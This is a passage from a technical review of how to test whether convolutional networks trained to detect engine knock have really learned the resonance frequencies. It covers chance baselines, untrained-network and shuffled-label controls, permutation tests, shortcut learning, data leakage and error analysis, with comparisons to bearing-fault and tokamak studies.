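| 11.3 | 10.71–11.84 | 1.13 |

The widths add up to 5.2 kHz, or 52% of the range, so a randomly placed peak matches a mode about half the time. If a first layer has four kernels and their peaks are placed randomly and independently, at least one of them matches a mode 95% of the time.

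These figures depend heavily on the tolerance and the number of modes. A 10% tolerance raises the coverage to 84%, and a 2% tolerance lowers it to 27%. The lowest mode of the 145 mm engines covers only 4% of the range, so a match with that mode would be much stronger evidence than a match with any of the ten, provided the mode was named in advance.

A chance match is even more likely for Ofner and colleagues' kernels, because a plain FFT of a short kernel has so few frequency bins. The four kernel lengths together give eight bins between 2.7 and 11.3 kHz, and all but Model c's bin at 10 kHz lie within 5% of a calculated mode. For Models a and d, whose spectra the group published, every bin in this range is a match. If the group padded the kernels with zeros before the FFT, peaks can fall between these bins, and the 52% figure is the better estimate.

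### The chance level of an alignment share

The same problem affects the share of attribution that Decker and colleagues computed for bearings. In the earlier example, the outer-ring fault frequency is 76 Hz. With ten further multiples, each within 2%, the accepted bands have a total width of

$$0.04 \times 76 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 11) \approx 201 \text{ Hz}.$$

This is 24% of the range up to the last multiple, 836 Hz, but only 0.6% of a spectrum that reaches 32 kHz. If every entry had the same score, the informative attribution share would equal these percentages. A measured share of 22% would therefore be slightly below chance if the spectrum ended at 836 Hz, but about 35 times the chance level if it ended at 32 kHz.

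The signal-to-noise version of the measure has the same ambiguity. The chance level, where all scores are equal, is −5 dB for the short range and −22 dB for the full spectrum. Decker and colleagues found negative ratios for faults that their simple detector missed, but over a full spectrum a ratio of −10 dB would still be well above chance. The accepted bands are also 40% narrower at 900 revolutions per minute than at 1,500, which may explain part of the low alignment at the slower shaft speed.

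Equal scores are a crude null hypothesis, because an envelope spectrum often has most of its energy at low frequencies, and attribution scores tend to follow the energy. If 60% of the total score lay below 836 Hz for reasons unrelated to the fault, the chance share would be about 14%. A researcher can measure the chance level by keeping the scores fixed, drawing a few hundred false fault frequencies (for example, between 60 and 95 Hz but not close to 76 Hz), and recomputing the share for each. If the true frequency gives a larger share than nearly all the false ones, the match is specific to that frequency and not just a result of higher scores at low frequencies.

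### What an untrained network shows

An untrained baseline repeats the check on a network with the same design but random weights. Schirrmeister and colleagues, for example, subtracted an untrained network's correlations from their EEG map. The baseline matters for filter spectra because random filters can look selective.

Take a kernel of $m$ independent weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. Averaged over many such kernels, the squared response $|H(f)|^2$ is $m\sigma^2$ at every frequency. In a single kernel, however, it varies a great deal. At each FFT entry other than zero and half the sampling rate, it follows an exponential distribution, and the entries are independent. A 30-weight kernel has 14 such entries, and the largest has an expected value of

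$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{14} \approx 3.3$$

times the average. The smallest is expected to be only a fourteenth of the average. A plot of an untrained kernel will therefore usually have a distinct peak, which is what Ofner and colleagues took as confirmation that the first layer had learned a sinusoidal pattern. For an 11-weight kernel, the expected maximum is 2.3 times the average.

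*Instabilities in Convnets for Raw Audio* (Haider, Lostanlen and colleagues, 2023) gives the theory for whole layers of random filters. The difference between how strongly a layer passes its best and worst frequencies grows with filter length and shrinks with the number of filters, so a few long filters give the most uneven response. The knock network has only four filters in its first layer. The paper also shows that a random layer's output is least predictable for signals that resemble shifted copies of themselves, such as a steady flute note. By its formula, the standard deviation of the output energy of four random 30-weight filters, across random starts, is 71% of the average for a constant signal but only 13% for a single impulse. The pressure hump changes little over 30 samples, so it behaves much like a constant signal. How strongly an untrained knock network passes the hump relative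 to the ringing therefore depends largely on chance.

In preliminary experiments, Haider and colleagues found that training did not compensate for this unevenness, though they say the question needs more work. If that holds for the knock network, some of the peaks in its trained filters may be left over from the random starting weights. A researcher can check this by saving the weights before training and plotting the filters' spectra from before and after.

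The layers after the filters don't remove this selectivity. Saxe, Koh and colleagues showed in *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning* that some networks that combine convolution and pooling are frequency selective even with random weights. A single filter illustrates why. If a network squares the filter's outputs and adds them up, the total is a sum over frequencies of the filter's squared response times the signal's squared strength. Among equally strong inputs, a pure tone at the filter's peak frequency therefore produces the largest total, wherever the tone starts. An untrained knock network could also have a peak in its band sensitivity for this reason.

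### Plausible explanations of random networks

Methods that look deeper into a network can also find structure where training has produced none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. Similarly, if a researcher runs independent tests on ten frequency bands at the usual 5% level, at least one band will look significant by chance 40% of the time.

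According to the paper, many methods have given plausible explanations for networks with random weights, including attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and causal abstraction. Circuit discovery looks for a small part of the network that reproduces its behaviour, and causal abstraction matches a network's internal steps to those of a simpler algorithm.

The paper also describes its own experiments with probes. In one, a linear probe classified film reviews as positive or negative from the activations of BERT, a language model. The probe did much better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer were its results statistically distinguishable from those of the same probe trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. A second experiment probed for the latitude and longitude of places named in a text. The model's initial word representations gave an $R^2$ of about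 0.45, which fell only to about 0.38 after they passed through random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the last layers the difference was clearly significant. Most of the apparent map was therefore already in the word representations, and training the later layers accounted only for the improvement over random layers.

An engine network could give the same kind of result. A probe for the strength of the ringing would probably work on an untrained network, since random filters let some ringing through. The network would encode the ringing, but not because of training.

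*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. They should state which question it answers, which forms of explanation they allowed and how they measured the error, and then report its uncertainty and test it against explicit alternatives. A network with random weights is one alternative. Others are networks with only one block randomised, networks trained on shuffled labels and partly trained networks. For a score $T$ that measures how well an explanation fits, the researcher computes $T_{\text{obs}}$ on the real network and $T_1, \dots, T_B$ on $B$ networks built under the null hypothesis. The p-value is

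$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1},$$

where # counts the null networks that do at least as well as the real one. The test is valid for any $B$, but the p-value can't be smaller than $1/(B+1)$. With 20 null networks, the minimum is already below 0.05.

The paper calls this test a low bar because several incompatible explanations may pass it. In its example, a system outputs 1 if either of two internal copies of the input is 1. The output can be reproduced perfectly by an explanation that includes only the first copy, only the second, or both. Setting a single copy to 1 while the input is 0 distinguishes these explanations. The same approach works for the network described earlier that outputs the larger of two mode strengths. Adding either mode to a normal cycle raises the output, which shows the network responds to both.

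The paper discusses the objection that the failures are specific to particular methods and that better methods will fix them. Its reply is that many proposed fixes, such as random baselines, are themselves statistical remedies that researchers introduced case by case. The paper also exempts exploratory work that generates hypotheses without testing them. By that standard, Ofner and colleagues could reasonably publish two suggestive spectra, but their conclusion about what the network learned would need a test.

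### Sanity checks for attribution and their critics

Years earlier, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had introduced two tests of this kind for attribution methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, using networks that classify images. In the first, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and checked whether the attribution map changed. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

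Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients, gave almost the same map whatever the weights were. Integrated gradients fell in between. The signs of the scores changed almost as soon as the group randomised the top layers, but the sizes of the scores still outlined the bird in the picture. The group also found that maps for a single random filter followed by ReLU resembled the output of an edge detector, which needs no training.

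Integrated gradients kept the outline because it multiplies gradients by the input, which also affects frequency checks. If a cycle's spectrum is ten times stronger at 3.9 kHz than at neighbouring frequencies, 3.9 kHz will typically get about ten times their score, even in an untrained network. The attribution would then agree with theory because the signal itself matches theory.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) later questioned how much the tests show about a method. Random noise passes the first test easily because two noisy maps never look alike, so the test favours noisy methods. In the paper's experiments, guided backpropagation clearly outperformed plain gradients and integrated gradients at predicting how the output changes when parts of an image are hidden. The paper also showed that randomising only the upper layers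 leaves much of the network's behaviour in place, so a faithful map should stay partly the same.

The outcome also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and both plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed. When an image has one central object, there is little else for a map to highlight, and a knocking cycle with one dominant spectral peak poses the same problem. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that results also vary with how the researcher draws the random weights.

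These replies are good reasons not to rank attribution methods by how much their maps change under randomisation, but an untrained network is still a valid baseline for judging a particular match. If a network with random weights gives the same peak at 3.9 kHz, the peak is not evidence of learning, whichever method produced it.

The baseline has to suit the check. Randomising the knock network from the output down would leave its first-layer spectra unchanged until the last step, so a check on those spectra has to randomise the first layer. For attributions, randomising layer by layer can work in a transformed domain. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) applied this method to scores over wavelets, which are short oscillations of different scales, and found that their correlation with the original scores fell as it randomised more layers.

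A newer version of the test would be less useful here. *REPEAT* (2024) and *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) save computation by measuring only how much more complex an explanation becomes when the whole network is random. A frequency check has to compare where the peaks are, which complexity doesn't show.

### Controls for a frequency check

Five controls cover the main ways in which a match can arise without the network having learned the predicted frequency.

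| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Same check on networks with random weights | The match comes from the architecture, the starting weights or the signal's own spectrum |
| Same check on networks trained with shuffled labels | Training on these signals produces the match whatever the labels are |
| Kernel lengths not tuned to a mode | The design puts the peak at the predicted frequency |
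| Results for all training runs and all channels | The published example is an exception |
| Modes, tolerance and frequency range fixed beforehand | The researcher chose a prediction to fit the peak |

A network may adapt its filters to any strong pattern in its input. A control with shuffled labels can detect this, unlike one with random weights. *Why Convolutional Networks Learn* (2020) mentions studies in which networks trained on images of pure noise still learned band-pass filters. However, *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023), a survey, warns that networks need long training and special settings to memorise shuffled labels.

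Ofner and colleagues don't report results for an untrained network or one trained on shuffled labels, and they did not use a stated tolerance or untuned kernels. The closest thing to a control is the overlap between the spectra of Models a and d, but two random spectra can also overlap. A version with 9 weights per kernel would help, because its only FFT entry in the range of the resonances is at 10 kHz, outside all the 5% bands. If the padded responses of the trained kernels still peaked near a mode, and those of untrained kernels did not, kernel length could not explain the match.

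The study also doesn't establish whether the published spectra are typical. The group trained each model ten times, which gives 40 networks and 160 first-layer kernels, but shows spectra only for the best-performing instances of two models. If each network had a one-in-five chance of producing a convincing spectrum by luck, at least one of ten would do so 89% of the time. The group selected instances for accuracy and not for how their spectra looked, so the selection bias is probably smaller than this example suggests. But Model d's test accuracy ranged only from 92.5% to 94.2% over the ten runs, so higher accuracy is a weak reason to show one instance and leave out the other nine.

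Individual channels can differ as well. *Interpretable Convolutional Filters with SincNet* (2018) shows that some filters in an ordinary network trained to recognise speakers have noisy responses or pass several separate bands. Ofner and colleagues discuss one spectrum per model without explaining how they combined the four kernels. They extracted the first-layer weights of every instance, so plotting all 160 responses would have taken little extra work.

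The published match is about what chance and the design of the kernels alone would produce. The network may still have learned the resonances, but its filter spectra are very weak evidence that it did.

### A permutation test

A permutation test combines most of these controls. It compares networks trained on the real labels with networks trained on rearranged ones, and it works with any measure of agreement. With band sensitivity as the measure, a test for the lowest mode of the 145 mm engines could run as follows.

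1. Before training, write down the prediction and the score. Here the prediction is the band from 3.3 to 4.1 kHz, the first of ten adjacent bands of equal width. The score $T$ is that band's share of the total sensitivity over all ten, measured on knocking test cycles from the 145 mm engines.
2. Train several networks on the real expert votes, for example five, from different random starting weights. Average $T$ over all of them to get $T_{\text{obs}}$.
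3. Rearrange the votes within each operating point. Ofner and colleagues note that knock seems to come in bursts of several cycles, so moving votes one at a time would destroy a pattern that has nothing to do with resonance. It is better to shift the whole list of votes by a random number of cycles and move those that run off the end to the beginning. This keeps the bursts and the share of knocking cycles at each operating point, but breaks the link between a cycle's ringing and its label.
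4. Train five new networks on the rearranged votes, for as many passes through the data as the real ones. The group's own stopping rule would end this training too early, because accuracy on the training and test cycles would soon diverge. Compute the average $T$ on the same test cycles as before.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with new random shifts, 99 times if possible. Nineteen repeats are enough to reach a p-value of 0.05.
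6. Compute the p-value with the formula above, and report it together with the difference between $T_{\text{obs}}$ and the average for rearranged votes.

For example, suppose the real networks have 31% of their sensitivity in the predicted band, and the networks trained on rearranged votes average 22% because the ringing is strong in that band anyway. Then only 9 percentage points are due to the labels, rather than the 21 points above an even split of 10%. If 4 of the 99 repeats reach 31% or more, the p-value is 5/100, or 0.05.

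## Other explanations for a match, and experiments that separate them

Suppose the knock network is most sensitive near 3.9 kHz and untrained networks are not, so chance can't explain the match. The network may still not be using the resonance as an engineer would hope. Besides the ringing of the gas, knocking and normal cycles in the data differ in engine and load, and their labels reflect the methods of the experts who assigned them. A network can use any of these differences, and some of them would also produce a match.

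### Labels from experts who look at spectra

Ofner and colleagues let the five experts judge the cycles with any tools they liked. The experts' criteria included the FFT of the pressure, its harmonics, heat release, sudden jumps in amplitude and differences from one cycle to the next. An engineer who knows the resonance formula will probably look for peaks at the calculated modes. The network was trained to predict the share of experts who voted for knock, so if it imitates them, it will be sensitive to the same frequencies.

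Such a network does rely on the ringing. But its training labels already reflect the theory, so the match doesn't independently confirm that these frequencies indicate knock. The network would also repeat the experts' mistakes. Draper found that light knock excites mainly high frequencies, and if the experts tend to overlook light knock, the network probably will too.

Kefalas and colleagues could reproduce 92% to 94% of the majority votes with a MAPO threshold tuned to each engine, so the votes seem to follow the ringing closely.

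To separate the experts' criterion from knock itself, a researcher needs labels from people who haven't seen a spectrum. For example, new experts could judge the cycles from heat release alone. The most informative cycles would be those with strong ringing but ordinary heat release, or the reverse. If the network's output on these cycles matches the original votes rather than the new labels, it has learned the spectral criterion. Relabelling every cycle would be expensive, but the researcher could start with the 954 on which the original experts disagreed.

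### Engine and load as clues

Someone who knows only which engine a cycle came from can predict knock better than chance. Engine B knocked in 1,077 of 1,500 cycles, engine A in 306 of 840 and engine C in 202 of 540. Answering "knock" for every cycle from B and "normal" for the others is right for 1,949 of 2,880 cycles (67.7%), compared with 55.0% for always answering "knock".

The network can probably identify the engine, because its input is the raw pressure. The mean effective pressure, a measure of load, ranged from 1 to 8 bar in engine A, from 5 to 18 bar in B and from 9 to 13 bar in C. Higher loads raise the whole pressure hump, so its height is a good indicator of the engine and the load.

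The engine alone can't explain an accuracy of 93.6%, but the operating point might explain much more. Ofner and colleagues don't give the number of knocking cycles at each point. Suppose that 95% of cycles knocked at ten of engine B's 15 points, and 25% at the other five, which roughly matches the engine's total. Giving the same answer for every cycle at an operating point would then be right for 88% of engine B's cycles.

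Such a shortcut could even produce a match with theory. Normal combustion also excites the resonances to some extent, at 3.9 kHz in the smaller engines and 3.0 kHz in the larger one. A network could use these frequencies to tell the engines apart, then give the usual answer for each. Its output would depend on a calculated resonance, even though it had learned nothing about how knock changes a cycle.

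The permutation test described earlier would expose a match that came only from this shortcut. It shuffles votes within each operating point, so the comparison networks can still learn which engines and points often knock. But a network may use both the shortcut and the ringing, and a low p-value doesn't show how much each contributes.

### Familiar operating points in the test set

The knock study's test set can't reveal such shortcuts because the group shuffled all the cycles with the same label before dividing them, to make sure that every operating point appeared in the training set. With a 70/30 split, an operating point with 60 cycles contributes about 42 to training and 18 to testing. Knock also comes in bursts, and at least one of a test cycle's two neighbours in the recording is in the training set about 91% of the time.

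This is an example of data leakage, in which the training and test sets share something that new data would not. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, measured how much leakage affects accuracy for bearings. Earlier studies compared networks trained on different splits, so a drop in accuracy could also have come from less varied training data. Vieira and colleagues instead trained a network once per split and changed only the test signals.

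The table shows the area under the ROC curve, averaged over fault types. For each fault type, the area is the probability that a signal with the fault gets a higher score than one without it, so guessing gives 50%. The Paderborn signals come from 17 bearings that were either undamaged or had real damage. In the Case Western Reserve experiment, each network was trained on only three signals, one for each fault type.

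| Test signals | Paderborn, raw vibration | Paderborn, envelope spectrum | Case Western, raw vibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| New bearings | 54.3% | 77.0% | 63.2% |
| Training bearings, new operating condition | 86.9% | 87.8% | 100% |
| Training bearings, repeat measurement | 98.6% | 100.0% | – |
| Unused part of training recordings | 98.6% | 100.0% | 100% |

When trained on raw vibration from the Paderborn dataset, the same network scored almost perfectly on repeat measurements of bearings it was trained on, but barely better than guessing on new bearings. Each bearing in the dataset has only one label, so a network can get the label right by recognising the bearing instead of the fault. With the envelope spectrum as input, the network did much better on new bearings, which suggests that this representation, which engineers use, makes the fault itself easier to learn. On bearings the network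 was trained on, the envelope spectrum had almost no advantage over raw vibration.

Leakage can also lead researchers to choose the wrong method, as a simulation by Vieira and colleagues shows. They gave each of 48 artificial bearings three features that weakly indicated a fault and one that strongly identified the bearing. The best possible detector using only the fault features is right 90.3% of the time. On new samples from the training bearings, logistic regression exceeded this limit, which it could do only by identifying the bearings. On new bearings, a simple decision tree outperformed logistic regression once the training set contained at least four bearings. Adding more training bearings also weakened the effect of leakage.

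The problem is common. Among 18 papers from 2025 on bearing faults, Vieira and colleagues found eight that split signals at random, nine that split them by operating condition or a similar criterion, and one that didn't explain its split. All 18 reported results of 94% or higher. A few studies that kept bearings separate also reported high accuracy, including 98.3% in the original Paderborn paper, but Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce these results.

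These findings make it more important to check whether the convolutional network of Decker and colleagues simply memorised the six undamaged bearings.

An operating point in the knock data is similar to a bearing, but it doesn't determine the label if both knocking and normal cycles occur there. The Ottawa bearing dataset is a closer comparison because it includes recordings of each bearing when healthy and at two stages of damage. In that dataset, testing on bearings seen in training raised the score for raw vibration only from 87.3% to 90.2%. Leakage in the knock study may be similarly small, but that depends on the unpublished knock rates.

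Ofner and colleagues suggest that their network generalises to unseen operating points, because very small training sets probably leave some points out. Such omissions are unlikely for engines A and B. The smallest training set contains 15% of the cycles from engines A and B and 5% from engine C. With random sampling, the chance that it misses at least one of engine A's 14 points is less than one in a thousand, and the chance is even smaller for engine B. For engine C, it is about 30% per split. Leaving out a whole engine would be a better test.

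### Shortcuts made of frequencies

A clue in the data doesn't always become a shortcut. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) reports on sound classifiers whose training data contained five planted false clues. The classifiers learned four. The paper's detection method described three of those correctly and the fourth, a wind noise, too vaguely. It found no shortcuts in classifiers that had none. The engine and load differences in the knock data are therefore a reason to test whether the network uses them, but they don't prove that it does.

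Shortcuts in sensor signals have received less attention than those in images. *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* (Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues, 2025) studies shortcuts based on individual points of a signal. The first value of a knock window would be a natural candidate for such a shortcut because it is always the pressure with the piston at the top of its stroke, which varies with the load and the engine.

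Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio looked for small sets of frequencies that are enough for a network to recognise an image (*Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, 2025). They kept random parts of the spectrum, selected the sets that gave the lowest error for each class, and refined the search in steps until about 5% of the frequencies remained. One network recognised 66% of window screen images when they were complete and 94% when they contained only the selected frequencies. The other frequencies apparently made the screens harder to recognise.

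Classes with strong shortcuts of this kind did better than others on blurred or noisy photographs, which mostly keep their texture, but worse on cartoons, paintings and similar versions, which don't. The most robust of the four networks had many strong shortcuts but also used other information.

A high recognition rate on filtered images can also mislead if the network gives the same answer to everything. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) checked for this in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* A network trained partly on images with altered textures recognised 98% of Siamese cats from 5% of the frequencies. But when the researchers filtered images of other classes in the same way, it labelled 55% of them as Siamese cats. If a network still answers "knock" when given only the resonance band of a knocking cycle, the researcher must also test it on normal cycles filtered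 in the same way.

The 2023 study also shows that a shortcut can still work on new data. An ordinary network recognised 80% of zebras from 5% of the frequencies, probably by their stripes. It classified only 3% of horses, which have a similar shape but no stripes, as zebras. It classified 43% of fishing vessels, which share textures with the container ships in its training data, as ships, above the average of 37% for the new test set. The researchers call such results an illusion of generalisation, because the shortcut is still present in the new images. A test on a new engine has the same weakness if the engine has the same bore and runs at similar loads.

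### What the transfer results rule out

Ofner and colleagues retrained Model d without data from one engine and tested it on that engine. After training on the two 145 mm engines, it correctly classified 75.0% of the 190 mm engine's cycles, while always answering "normal" would give 62.6%. At least three explanations predict a drop from the usual 94%.

The first explanation is that the network relies on the resonance frequencies of the smaller bore. It would then overlook much of the ringing in engine C and miss knocking cycles. The second is that the network uses load as a shortcut. In the training data, every operating point above 8 bar came from engine B, where 72% of cycles knocked. Engine C ran at 9 to 13 bar, so the network would raise too many false alarms. The third is that the network responds to ringing at any frequency, but with a sensitivity that suits only the smaller engines.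 MAPO, which uses only the size of the ringing, had the same problem. With a threshold chosen on engines A and B, its accuracy fell from 93.2% on those engines to 64.8% on C.

These explanations predict different kinds of errors, but the group reports only overall accuracy. Counting misses and false alarms would take almost no extra work.

Another of their experiments provides indirect evidence. When they added 67 normal cycles from engine C to a somewhat smaller training set from A and B, accuracy on C rose to 89.0%. Adding 108 cycles, about 40 of them knocking, gave 87.5%. The network therefore improved a lot without training on any knocking cycles from the larger engine, and including them did not visibly improve accuracy further.

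Training on normal cycles can reduce the network's false alarms, but these cycles contain little information about how knock sounds in a larger cylinder. The original accuracy of 75.0% corresponds to 135 errors in 540 cycles. If the group tested the retrained network on the remaining 473 cycles, the network made about 52 errors. If adding normal cycles did not reduce misses, then at most 52 of the original errors were misses and at least 83 were false alarms.

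This fits the load shortcut and the unsuitable sensitivity better than it fits a network tuned to the frequencies of one bore. The argument isn't conclusive, because retraining can change how a network uses all of its inputs. Once the load no longer predicted knock, for instance, the network might have relied more on the ringing and missed fewer cycles.

The test on engine B rules out the simplest shortcut, which is to call every cycle normal. After training on engines A and C, where only 37% of cycles knocked, the network classified 90.3% of engine B's cycles correctly. Calling every cycle normal would have scored 28%. All of engine B's operating points were new to this network, yet it scored only about four points lower than a network trained on cycles from B, so leakage from shared operating points can't explain most of its accuracy on B. But B has the same bore as A and a pre-chamber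 like C, so the result doesn't show how the network performs when the resonance frequency changes.

### Exchanging the resonance band

Five experiments could separate reliance on the resonance from reliance on engine or load.

| Experiment | Result if the network relies on the resonance | Result if it relies on engine or load | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange the resonance band between a knocking and a normal cycle | Scores move towards each other or swap | Scores barely change | Minutes of computing |
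| Retrain on slow pressure changes only | Accuracy falls sharply | Accuracy stays high | Ten training runs |
| Compare cycles within one operating point | Knocking cycles still score higher | Ranking is close to chance | Almost none with existing predictions |
| Compare sensitivity at two bores | Sensitive frequencies fall by a factor of 0.76 | No shift by that factor | Minutes, or new recordings for a third bore |
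| Inspect the errors | False alarms ring strongly | False alarms come from points where knock is common | A few hours of an engineer's time |

Ofner and colleagues reported accuracy on unseen engines but did none of the other tests. None of the five tests can show whether the network learned the physics of knock or the experts' spectral criterion, because the network would respond to the ringing in either case.

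For the band exchange, a researcher pairs a knocking cycle $x_K$ with a normal cycle $x_N$ from the same engine and operating point, so that engine and load are equal. The researcher then swaps the DFT entries from 3.3 to 4.1 kHz, with the precautions against filtering artefacts described earlier. Let $x_{N\leftarrow K}$ be the normal cycle with the knocking cycle's band, $x_{K\leftarrow N}$ the reverse, and $s$ the network's score before its final function. Two fractions describe the result:

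$$\rho_{\text{add}} = \frac{s(x_{N\leftarrow K}) - s(x_N)}{s(x_K) - s(x_N)}, \qquad \rho_{\text{remove}} = \frac{s(x_K) - s(x_{K\leftarrow N})}{s(x_K) - s(x_N)}.$$

If the band accounts for the entire difference between the two cycles, both fractions are 1. If the network uses only the engine or the load, the two original scores should be almost equal, and the exchange should not change them. If it uses some other difference between the cycles, such as the height of the pressure peak, the scores differ but both fractions are close to 0.

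The two fractions can also differ. Suppose the normal cycle scores −3 and the knocking cycle scores 4. The normal cycle's score rises to 2.6 when it receives the knocking band, but the knocking cycle's score falls only to 3.3 when it loses that band. Then $\rho_{\text{add}}$ is 0.8 and $\rho_{\text{remove}}$ is 0.1. The band is nearly enough to produce a knock prediction, but the knocking cycle contains other signs that can replace it, perhaps the higher modes. Exchanging all the modes at once would test this.

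The experiment needs the recordings and the trained weights, but no further training. Ten partners for each of the 1,585 knocking cycles, ten bands and both directions give 317,000 altered cycles. The network can classify these in about five minutes at one millisecond each.

### Retraining and comparing within an operating point

Retraining can measure how accurate a network could be using only the shortcut. The researcher removes everything above 2 kHz from all training and test cycles, which leaves the hump but none of the calculated modes, and trains new networks. If they reach 70%, the hump contains too little information, at least for this design, to explain the original network's accuracy of 93.6%, so that network must use faster changes in pressure. If they reach 92%, the result is ambiguous, because the original network could have used either source.

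Removing only the lowest mode would be less informative, because the network could learn to use the higher modes instead during retraining. Franz and colleagues used the same design when they retrained their wing network on mean pressures alone. For the knock network, 200 passes through 2,016 training cycles would take about 20 minutes if each training step takes three times as long as a classification, so ten splits would take three to four hours.

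Comparing cycles within one operating point takes even less work, because it needs only the existing predictions. For each point, the researcher pairs every knocking test cycle with every normal one and counts how often the knocking cycle gets the higher score. A network that recognises only the engine and the load would score the knocking cycle higher about half the time. Points where nearly every cycle has the same label contribute little to this comparison.

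A stricter version trains the network 38 times, leaving out a different operating point each time. This is similar to keeping bearings separate, as Vieira and colleagues recommend. Even then, cycles at the same operating point differ in more than their ringing. Some burn earlier, reach a higher peak pressure and are probably more likely to knock. The researcher can limit the comparison to cycles with similar peak pressures, but this leaves fewer pairs.

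### Changing the bore or the gas temperature

Draper's formula predicts how the sensitive frequencies should change from one engine to another. At the same gas temperature, every mode of an engine with a 190 mm bore has 145/190 = 0.76 times the frequency of the same mode in an engine with a 145 mm bore. A resonance of the pressure sensor or its mounting would have the same frequency in both engines. A network that had learned this resonance might match a calculated mode in one engine by accident, but its sensitive frequency would not change with the bore.

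All the modes shift by the same factor, so the researcher can use the whole sensitivity profile instead of a single peak. The larger engine's profile should resemble the profile for the smaller ones, compressed by a factor that the researcher estimates from the data. A factor near 0.76 supports the resonance, and a factor near 1 suggests a fixed frequency. Engine C ran on leaner mixtures, so its gas was probably cooler and the expected factor is slightly lower. If the gas was 10% cooler, the expected factor would be 0.72.

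Removing one band at a time from real cycles should shift the sensitivity profile of any network that uses ringing, even one that responds to ringing at any frequency, because the larger engine rings at a lower frequency. The tuning curve described earlier is a harder test, because it shifts only if the network has learned which frequencies belong to which engine.

A researcher could run a similar test within one engine by varying the gas temperature, but the effect is smaller. If the leanest cycles are 20% cooler than the richest, the lowest mode falls by 410 Hz, compared with 930 Hz for the change of bore, so the test would need many cycles. Lean and rich operating points may also differ in load, so the researcher would have to match the load between them.

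The bearing experiment by Decker and colleagues comes closest to this design, since the lower shaft speed multiplied every fault frequency by 0.6. Alignment with the new frequency was low, but they did not report attribution near the old one, which would help explain why. If a fault frequency moved from 76 to 46 Hz and attribution stayed high at 76 Hz, the network had learned a fixed frequency. Low attribution at both frequencies would suggest that it used something else.

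### Errors that contain the same pattern

A network's mistakes can show which pattern it responds to, because in a false alarm the pattern doesn't match the label. One example comes from a study of plasma in a tokamak, a ring-shaped device for nuclear fusion. Disturbances in the plasma, called modes, rotate around the ring and appear in density measurements as oscillations of several kilohertz. A mode often slows down as it grows. If it stops rotating, it becomes a locked mode, which can end the experiment abruptly.

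Clark, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026), in *CNN-Based Locked Mode Detection and Prospects for Prediction Utilizing Density Fluctuation Signals*, trained a convolutional network to warn of locked modes. They used 121 plasma discharges with 139 locked modes from the DIII-D tokamak in the United States. Each input was a spectrogram showing how the strength of each frequency up to 25 kHz changed over 90 milliseconds. They labeled an input as an emergency only if it contained a mode at or below 5 kHz that was falling in frequency and would lock within 100 milliseconds. If a mode was slowing but did not lock in that time, they labeled the input as no warning.

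The group also guarded against leakage more carefully than the knock study did. They kept discharges in chronological order, divided them into ten blocks and tested each network on a block not used to train it. On these blocks, 73% of the emergency predictions were correct, and the networks detected 77% of the time steps labeled as emergencies.

To examine the errors, Clark and colleagues found the lowest peak of the spectrum at each time step, fitted a straight line through these peaks and extended it to 0 kHz. The line reached zero within one second for 85% of the correct emergency predictions and 64% of the false ones. Within 300 milliseconds, the figures were 79% and 50%. In many false alarms, therefore, the mode was slowing but did not lock in time. The group concludes that the network detects low, falling frequencies but does not reliably predict whether the fall will continue.

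The correct alarms alone would be weak evidence, because the definition of an emergency already requires a falling frequency. The false alarms are more informative, because the researchers had deliberately labelled such near misses as no warning. A missed event supports the same explanation, since the frequency fell in steps instead of steadily and the network did not consistently recognise the danger.

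Clark and colleagues call the line fit crude, and noise can spoil it. They also give no comparable percentages for periods without an alarm. If half of those periods also contained a falling line, the 64% would be much weaker evidence. Altering the falling frequency in otherwise unchanged spectrograms would be a more direct test.

The group improved the detector by accepting only alarms that lasted at least 50 milliseconds and had a clear margin over the other labels. The detector then found 88.5% of the locked modes, and 83.7% of its alarms were correct. But the network reacts to a mode that is already slowing down, and for 57% of the detected events the first alarm came no more than 50 milliseconds before locking, so the required wait used up all the warning time.

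The same inspection would be easy for knock, because model d makes about 55 errors among the 864 test cycles of a split. If the model relies on the resonance, normal cycles that it wrongly calls knocking should ring more strongly near the calculated modes than other normal cycles from the same operating point, and the knocking cycles it misses should ring weakly. If it uses the load, the false alarms should come mostly from operating points where knock is common, whether or not the gas rings.

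It is safer to make this comparison on cycles where all five experts agreed, because when the vote was three to two, the label may be wrong instead of the network. Ofner and colleagues report that their models almost never give a high rating to a cycle with few votes for knock, or a low rating to one with many. A single split would therefore leave only a few clear errors, so the researcher would have to collect them from all ten splits.
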